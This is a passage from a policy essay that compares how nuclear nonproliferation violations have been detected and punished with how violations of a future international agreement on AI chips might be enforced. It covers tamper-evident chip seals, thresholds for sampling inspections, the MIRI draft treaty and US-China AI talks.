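Selection affects the evidence on air strikes too. *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace* (Fuhrmann and Kreps, 2010) found that governments were much more likely to attack, or seriously consider attacking, the nuclear facilities of countries they had already fought. The estimate for earlier violent conflict was 2.845, with a standard error of 1.006, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. Other researchers later reproduced this figure from the original data and code, which confirms the calculation but does not show that the explanation is correct.

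Countries with violent enemies have more reason to want nuclear weapons, so if a programme continues after being bombed, a comparison with an unbombed programme elsewhere is not enough alone to show that the bombing failed.

Miller's results imply that punishing one violator may be worthwhile even if it never gives in, because other governments are watching. They also watch how states that comply are treated. In *The Eroding Value of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (2019), written for the think tank CNAS, Miller argued that sanctions deter a government only if it believes it can avoid them by not seeking nuclear weapons. He thought the United States had damaged that belief through its treatment of Iraq, North Korea, Libya and Iran.

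Miller's four examples vary in strength. Iran was keeping to the main limits when the United States left the agreement. North Korea had begun secret enrichment, although he points out that the United States had already delayed the benefits it had promised.

Miller suggested giving relief quickly, with government export credits if necessary, and putting nuclear limits ahead of other disputes. He also wanted Congress to have the chance to pass a resolution against any deal, so that deals that survived would have broader support. Congress had that chance with the 2015 Iran agreement and failed to block it, but the next president still pulled out.

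### "After detection, what?"

Before the NPT existed, diplomats were arguing about how to detect violations of a future arms control treaty. The American strategist Fred Charles Iklé replied in *After Detection – What?* (1961) that "detecting violations is not enough" (quoted in The Foreign Service Journal, 2009). He focused on the political and military consequences, because these decide whether the violator gains in the end. Roberts (2001), in *Revisiting Fred Iklé's 1961 Question*, still considered what should follow detection the fundamental question about compliance.

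Iklé had set out the possible consequences a year earlier in a study for the RAND Corporation, a research institute. Ikle (1960), in *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements*, discussed four:

- World opinion turns against the violator.
- The injured country responds politically.
- The injured country takes the military steps that it would have taken if there had been no agreement.
- The injured country goes further than that, with additional military or political measures.

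When two rivals have both limited their weapons, the natural response to a violation is to restore the military balance, because each can resume what it gave up. This works badly under the NPT. If Japan or South Korea responded to North Korea by building its own bomb, it would break the same treaty. The countries most threatened by a violation have therefore relied on condemnation and sanctions, which were often too weak, or on the threat of force, which sometimes did far too much harm.

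Goldschmidt's answer was to have the Security Council decide some of the consequences before the next violation. In 2006 he proposed a standing resolution under Chapter VII that would apply to any state the IAEA found in non-compliance. Three measures would take effect automatically:

1. Inspectors would have immediate access to all places, data and people until the IAEA could conclude that the state had declared everything.
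2. The state would have 60 days to accept an older type of safeguards agreement for all its nuclear facilities, one that would stay in force if it left the NPT.
3. The state would have to suspend enrichment, reprocessing and similar work for ten years, and the Council could extend the suspension.

The suspension could end early if the state was meeting its obligations and other countries cut off a power plant's fuel for political reasons. The resolution would not impose sanctions or authorise force.

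Goldschmidt was trying to fix a weakness in the inspectors' authority. In January 2005, Iran let them choose only one of the four areas they wanted to visit at the Parchin military base, and no more than five buildings within it. They got into another area ten months later, by which time Iran could have removed any evidence. The Board could urge Iran to be more open, but its request had no legal force.

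In 2008 Goldschmidt added a model temporary protocol to the plan to set out the inspectors' extra powers. By 2009 he had narrowed the suspension so that it would apply only to a state that did not cooperate fully.

The Council has never adopted Goldschmidt's proposed resolution. Its members have not jointly explained why, but their behaviour suggests several reasons. Any permanent member could veto it, and in July 2006 Russia and China rejected automatic sanctions even for Iran. Goldschmidt's measures were milder, but by accepting them the two governments would still have given up the chance to bargain over each case, including those involving friendly states. The United States might also have wanted to keep that chance in South Korea's case in 2004.

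Many governments without nuclear weapons also defend their right to enrich uranium and dislike new duties imposed by a Council on which most of them have no seat. Several complained in 2004 that the Council was making law for all states when it ordered them to keep banned weapons from terrorists.

Automatic measures could make findings harder to obtain. Some of the Board members who abstained on Iran in 2005 might have voted against the finding if it had immediately required a ten-year suspension. Automatic measures would also remove some of the discretion that Findlay wants the Board to keep.

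The access rule would be the easiest part to defend, since it would only require a violator to prove that it has nothing more to hide. Under the rule, Syria would have had a binding duty to open the three sites connected with the reactor on the day of the 2011 finding, and Russia and China could not have prevented that by calling the matter closed. But if Assad had refused, the Council would have needed another vote to punish him, which Russia or China could have vetoed.

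## What the record implies for a finding of chip tampering

Goldschmidt wanted governments to decide the consequences of a violation before the next one happened. They still have time to do this for AI chips, because no international agreement restricts how the chips are used. There is also no international body to receive an inspector's report of a broken seal.

### Governed chips and their seals

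Companies train the most capable AI models on thousands of specialised chips that work together for months. *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a RAND working paper (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), compares these chips with an AI company's datasets and algorithms, which take up almost no space. The chips have few other uses and usually sit in large buildings that consume a great deal of electricity, so inspectors could find and count them.

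A chip is governed if a law or agreement restricts or monitors its use. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) describes one proposed design, the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, in which an extra processor on the device would let outsiders verify claims about the chip's past and future behaviour. Their technical companion paper, *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), adds a secure enclosure to the design.

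These claims are worth little if someone has interfered with the device. Tamper evidence is a seal, sensor or electronic record that reveals interference, even if it cannot prevent it. The IAEA has more than 23,000 seals at nuclear plants around the world, according to figures quoted in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). The largest data centres hold more than 100,000 chips each, so sealing every chip in one of them could take more seals than the IAEA uses worldwide.

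Much of the verification technology is still unbuilt or untested. Baker and colleagues describe six layers of verification. Three are technical and consist of security features in the chips, devices that tap the network between chips, and sensors that measure things like power use. The other three are national intelligence, whistleblowers and interviews with staff. The layers that depend on people could be ready soonest. A determined government could probably get around the technical ones until researchers have made much more progress. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that chip features able to resist a competent state would take two to five years to develop.

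### An alert channel without inspectors

The United States and China took a first step at a summit in Washington in September 2026. They set up a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", named after the Trump administration's preferred term for AI, and agreed to create a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other (Khaleej Times, *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents*, 2026). US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 10 November that he also expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026).

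The channel still lacks basic rules. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the technology analyst Paul Triolo said that each government would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents. The two governments would then need to agree on which incidents were serious enough to report to each other. A week after Bessent's speech, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that public statements did not cover who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert.

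Trump and Xi Jinping met again in Shenzhen in November. They agreed that no major military operation should begin unless a human is involved, Bessent said in The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. Neither government has explained how this would work in practice, according to Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*.

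Nothing announced so far would let inspectors into a data centre. The alert channel relies on governments to report their own incidents, and a government that had secretly opened its chips would have no reason to do so.

### What the proposals say should follow detection

Baker and colleagues list five responses to ambiguous evidence, from mildest to harshest:

1. The inspectors ask for clarification.
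2. They investigate the suspicious site, activity or staff more closely.
3. They use more intrusive methods than the agreement normally allows.
4. In extreme cases, they demand that the state switch off some or all of its AI chips while they investigate.
5. The enforcing governments impose part of a penalty, or impose it with some probability, so that a state cannot hide a large violation among many small ambiguous ones.

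The list is a sensible way to deal with doubt, which the IAEA's Statute hardly mentions. But it omits who decides to move to the next step, how long each step may take, and when a penalty ends.

Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) go much further, with a draft treaty that would ban large training runs and put nearly all AI chips under monitoring. MIRI is an American group that believes AI far more capable than humans could cause human extinction. They acknowledge that governments are not yet willing to sign such a treaty, but the draft is useful here because it covers every step from accusation to the use of force.

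An accused state would have 36 hours to acknowledge a complaint and five days to answer it. The Executive Council, which would initially consist of the United States and China, could then order an inspection. If the council found a violation, it could demand extra monitoring, make the state give up chips, call for sanctions or recommend "Protective Actions", which include sabotage and air strikes.

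| Question | MIRI draft | Nuclear rules |
|---|---|---|
| How soon must a state open a suspected site? | Within 24 hours of the Council's call | No fixed deadline in the standard agreement, and up to 24 days in the 2015 Iran deal |
| Who can find a violation? | The United States and China, if both agree | A majority of the IAEA Board |
| How soon must they decide? | No deadline | No deadline |
| Who may authorise force? | Any member may act on credible evidence, and the Council reviews the action | The Security Council |
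| How can a state leave? | With 12 months' notice, after giving up or disabling its large chip clusters | With three months' notice, keeping its plants |

The draft sets short deadlines for the accused party but none for those who judge the case. It also makes no exception to the consensus rule when the accused is the United States or China, so either country could block an inspection of its own data centres and a finding against itself. The other could still act alone under the Protective Actions clause. In a dispute between these two main parties, the draft therefore provides few steps between a complaint and unilateral action.

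Neither proposal says how many broken seals would amount to a violation.

### How many broken seals are too many?

Suppose a state has 100,000 governed chips, each with a seal. One seal in 1,000 breaks without tampering, perhaps from rough handling or weak glue. Inspectors check 500 chips at random.

If nobody has cheated, about 100 seals are broken. The inspectors check one chip in 200, so on average they find 0.5 broken seals. If the state has secretly opened 1,000 chips, about 1,100 seals are broken and the inspectors find 5.5 on average.

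A single inspection will seldom match the average, so the inspectors need to know how often each result would occur by chance:

| Broken seals found | Chance if nobody cheated | Chance if the state opened 1,000 chips |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 61% | 0.4% |
| 1 | 30% | 2% |
| 2 | 8% | 6% |
| 3 | 1.3% | 11% |
| 4 | 0.2% | 16% |
| 5 or more | 0.02% | 64% |

One broken seal is thus fairly ordinary for an honest state. It is evidence against cheating on this scale, because a state that had opened 1,000 chips would usually have more broken seals in the sample. Two broken seals are about equally likely whether or not the state has cheated. Exactly five are roughly 1,100 times more likely if it has cheated.

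The inspectors' confidence should also depend on how likely they thought cheating was beforehand. If they had put the chance at 1 in 100, four broken seals would raise it to about 50% and five to about 92%. Five would therefore meet Carlson's balance-of-probabilities standard, while four would leave the case undecided.

These figures depend on the rate of innocent breakage. If it were really one seal in 100, an honest state would average five broken seals per inspection. Once there was an accusation, the accused government would have an incentive to claim a high rate and its accuser a low one. Both should therefore test the seals and agree on the rate before anyone is under suspicion. They should also agree on how to treat seals that break together, since one badly packed shipment could break dozens.

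Governments would need to set the threshold for a finding of tampering before any case arises. The IAEA Board treated South Korea and Iran differently partly because it judged each case after it knew who was accused. If governments had to decide whether three broken seals were too many after discovering three in an ally's data centre, they would probably find an innocent explanation.

No single threshold works well with a sample of 500. If the threshold were two broken seals, inspectors would accuse an honest state in 9% of inspections. If it were five, they would miss more than a third of states that had opened 1,000 chips.

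A second, larger sample solves most of this problem. Suppose at least two broken seals in the first sample trigger a check of another 2,000 chips, and at least eight in the second count as a violation. An honest state would average two broken seals in the second sample, while the cheater would average 22. Together, the two checks would catch about 97% of such cheaters and wrongly flag an honest state about once in 10,000 inspections. With monthly inspections, an honest state would face the second check about once a year, which is tolerable. But the state would have to leave its chips and seals untouched between the two checks.

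A state that opened only 200 chips would be much harder to catch, and would pass the first check more than half the time. Nuclear inspectors plan their work around a "significant quantity" of material, roughly the amount needed for one bomb. An agreement on chips would similarly need to define the smallest number of opened chips that matters before inspectors could work out how many chips to check.

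### Who decides, and what counts as a violation

Under the nuclear rules, the IAEA Board makes findings and the Security Council decides on penalties, whereas the MIRI draft gives both decisions to the United States and China. That arrangement might work well against a smaller country, but a finding that China or the United States had cheated would need the accused government's agreement.

It would be better for a technical body with inspectors from several countries to count the seals and announce whether the number had passed the agreed threshold, leaving governments to decide only the penalties. The IAEA relied on its own technical judgment in this way when it demolished Al Atheer in Iraq.

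Findlay fears that inspectors who rule on compliance will lose their reputation for neutrality. The risk is smaller if governments have already set the number of tampered chips that counts as a violation and inspectors only report how many they found.

The technical body would also need secure funding and a mandate with no expiry date. Russia was able to close the UN's expert panel on North Korea because the panel's mandate required an annual renewal vote. Under the MIRI draft, the Executive Council adopts the budget by consensus, so either government could block the inspectors' funding.

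The agreement should also list the acts that count as violations, as Goldschmidt wanted for nuclear safeguards. A broken seal shows that someone may have opened a chip, but not what the chip did afterwards. If a finding required proof of an illegal training run, a state could delay it for years by withholding records. Paragraph 19 of the standard safeguards agreement avoids this problem because the Board can act when inspectors are unable to verify that nothing is wrong. For chips, the list could include:

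- a number of broken seals above the agreed threshold;
- failure to open a site by the deadline, which Baker and colleagues would allow inspectors to treat as a sign of a violation;
- failure to report a broken seal that the owner knew about;
- moving or destroying chips without notice.

Iraq's secret destruction of equipment in 1991 shows why the last item belongs there. Scher and colleagues would require 14 days' notice before anyone moved chips, and would count broken or discarded chips as working until inspectors certified their destruction.

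An owner who promptly reports a broken seal should normally face no more than a check and a new seal. Romania and South Korea disclosed past nuclear work to the IAEA and were not punished. If every report led to a penalty, data-centre staff would learn not to report broken seals, and inspectors would lose the information they need to estimate how often seals break without tampering.

### How soon consequences should follow

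According to the MIRI draft, 16 of Nvidia's widely used H100 chips would take about two years to reach the draft's limit of 10²⁴ calculations for a single training run. At the same rate, the 1,000 opened chips in the example would reach it in about 12 days. They would need about seven weeks to match the computation used to train DeepSeek-R1, a capable Chinese model released in January 2025.

Even the Board's quickest finding, on Iraq, took several weeks, which might be too long to stop the cheater in the example. A larger training run, using thousands of chips for several months, would leave more time, but still much less than most nuclear cases took.

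In the nuclear cases, an early freeze seemed to matter more than an early penalty, so the first consequence should be a pause in the use of the suspect chips, starting as soon as the first check gives a bad result. A pause would also give the accused state a reason to cooperate, because it would lose valuable computing time until inspectors finished.

Remote disabling would let an outside authority enforce the pause without entering the building, but Baker and colleagues suggest requiring several parties to approve it.

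A pause costs an honest owner money, and a rival could abuse it to slow a competitor, so it should cover only the suspect chips and end automatically within days unless the second check confirms the first. If it does, the pause could continue until both governments agree to lift it, an idea borrowed from snapback. Further penalties could wait for a slower decision, since the suspect chips would be idle.

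### Keeping inspectors in after a finding

Iran was able to retaliate against its 2006 referral by withdrawing cooperation, because much of that cooperation was voluntary. The wider access that follows a finding should be compulsory from the outset, as in Goldschmidt's model resolution. Some of the more intrusive checks that Baker and colleagues suggest would still depend on the accused state's cooperation, and a guilty state has the most reason to refuse.

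A legal duty would not stop a government from expelling inspectors, as North Korea did in 2002. The MIRI draft requires a withdrawing state to surrender or disable its large chip clusters during a one-year notice period. This rule is better than the NPT's, but a state that wanted to keep its chips could ignore it. Inspectors stay longer where the host benefits from their presence, as at Iran's Bushehr reactor. Operators of governed data centres would have a similar reason to keep inspectors if they could legally run their chips only while inspectors had access.

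Air strikes would probably end that access. Scher and colleagues cite the 1998 bombing of Iraq and the 2025 strikes on Iran as precedents for Protective Actions, but note that precedents show only that such actions are possible, not that they work. In both cases inspectors lost access to the sites that mattered most.

Bombing a data centre would also destroy the seals. Investigators might then be unable to tell whether a missing chip had burned or been removed beforehand, much the same problem as with Iran's enriched uranium. Under the draft, officials could search any vehicle leaving the site in the hours before an inspection. Such a rule would have made Iraq's convoy of calutron parts much easier to stop.

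### Closing the file

To avoid an open-ended case like Iraq's, an agreement on chips should establish, before any dispute arises, which tasks a state must complete to close a case and what it is promised in return. For the state in the example, the tasks might be to account for every chip by serial number, replace the broken seals, hand over the opened chips' usage records, and accept more frequent inspections for a fixed period.

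The MIRI draft is weakest on how a Protective Action ends. The action ends when the coalition certifies that the dangerous activity has stopped, when the accused state gives up its chips or other relevant assets, or when the attacking government decides that the threat is over. The draft sets no deadline for the coalition's certification or the attacking government's decision, so an accused state could end up in the same kind of stalemate as Iraq in 1997.

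Governments would also have to accept some uncertainty about the past. After inspectors shipped Iraq's reactor fuel abroad, governments knew that Iraq no longer had it. But a trained AI model is a set of files that can fit on ordinary storage drives, so handing over one copy does not prove that there are no others. If the opened chips had finished a forbidden training run, no inspection could show that every copy of the resulting model was gone.

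Demanding complete proof would recreate the cheater's dilemma. The long-term monitoring that ElBaradei proposed for Iraq in 2003 would suit chips better. The file could close once inspectors had accounted for the hardware and the extra inspections had found nothing new, though the original finding would stay on record.

### Where the nuclear comparison fails

Chips are far more numerous than reactors or enrichment plants, so sampling is useful but small losses are easy to overlook. A thousand chips would fill about 125 servers of a common type, which a few lorries could carry. Chips also leave less evidence of their use. Uranium particles exposed secret work in Iran and Syria, but a computer room might hold no comparable trace of a training run. An unbroken record from seals and sensors therefore matters even more for chips than for uranium.

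AI chips also differ from plutonium in how long they last. North Korea's used fuel was as dangerous in 2002 as in 1994, but Scher and colleagues put the working life of AI chips at only a few years. A freeze of three or four years would therefore remove much of a chip stockpile's value, whereas the same freeze on plutonium would only postpone the problem.

Better training methods partly offset this advantage. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls by two thirds each year. At that rate, after two years, 1,000 old chips could do what had taken 9,000. An agreement that limited chips but not research would need to lower its threshold repeatedly.

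Chip suppliers offer more leverage over a violator than suppliers did in most of the nuclear cases. Nvidia designs most AI chips, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90% of the most advanced processors, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of a machine needed to produce them. Cutting off supply would deny a violator new chips but leave it the ones it had. The threat would be less effective against China, which the United States already bars from buying the best chips. Miller found that dependence on the United States deterred governments from starting nuclear programmes, and dependence on chip suppliers may similarly deter countries from cheating.

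The largest difference between the nuclear cases and chip tampering is who the violators might be. None of the eight states in the nuclear record was a permanent member of the Security Council or had a working nuclear arsenal when inspectors first caught it. The United States and China, the two countries with the most advanced AI, are permanent members with nuclear arsenals, and no coalition could bomb a data centre in either country without risking nuclear war. Sanctions between them would also hurt the country imposing them far more than sanctions on Libya or North Korea hurt the countries that imposed those.

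Iklé's original question was about rivals like these. If one side breaks a limit on training, the other can resume its own training without a vote and without attacking anyone. The threat to do so is more credible than most threats made against Iran, but carrying it out would restart the competition the agreement was meant to restrain. A more measured response would let the injured side exempt as many chips from the limits as the violator had tampered with, then return them to the limits once inspectors confirmed that the violation had ended.
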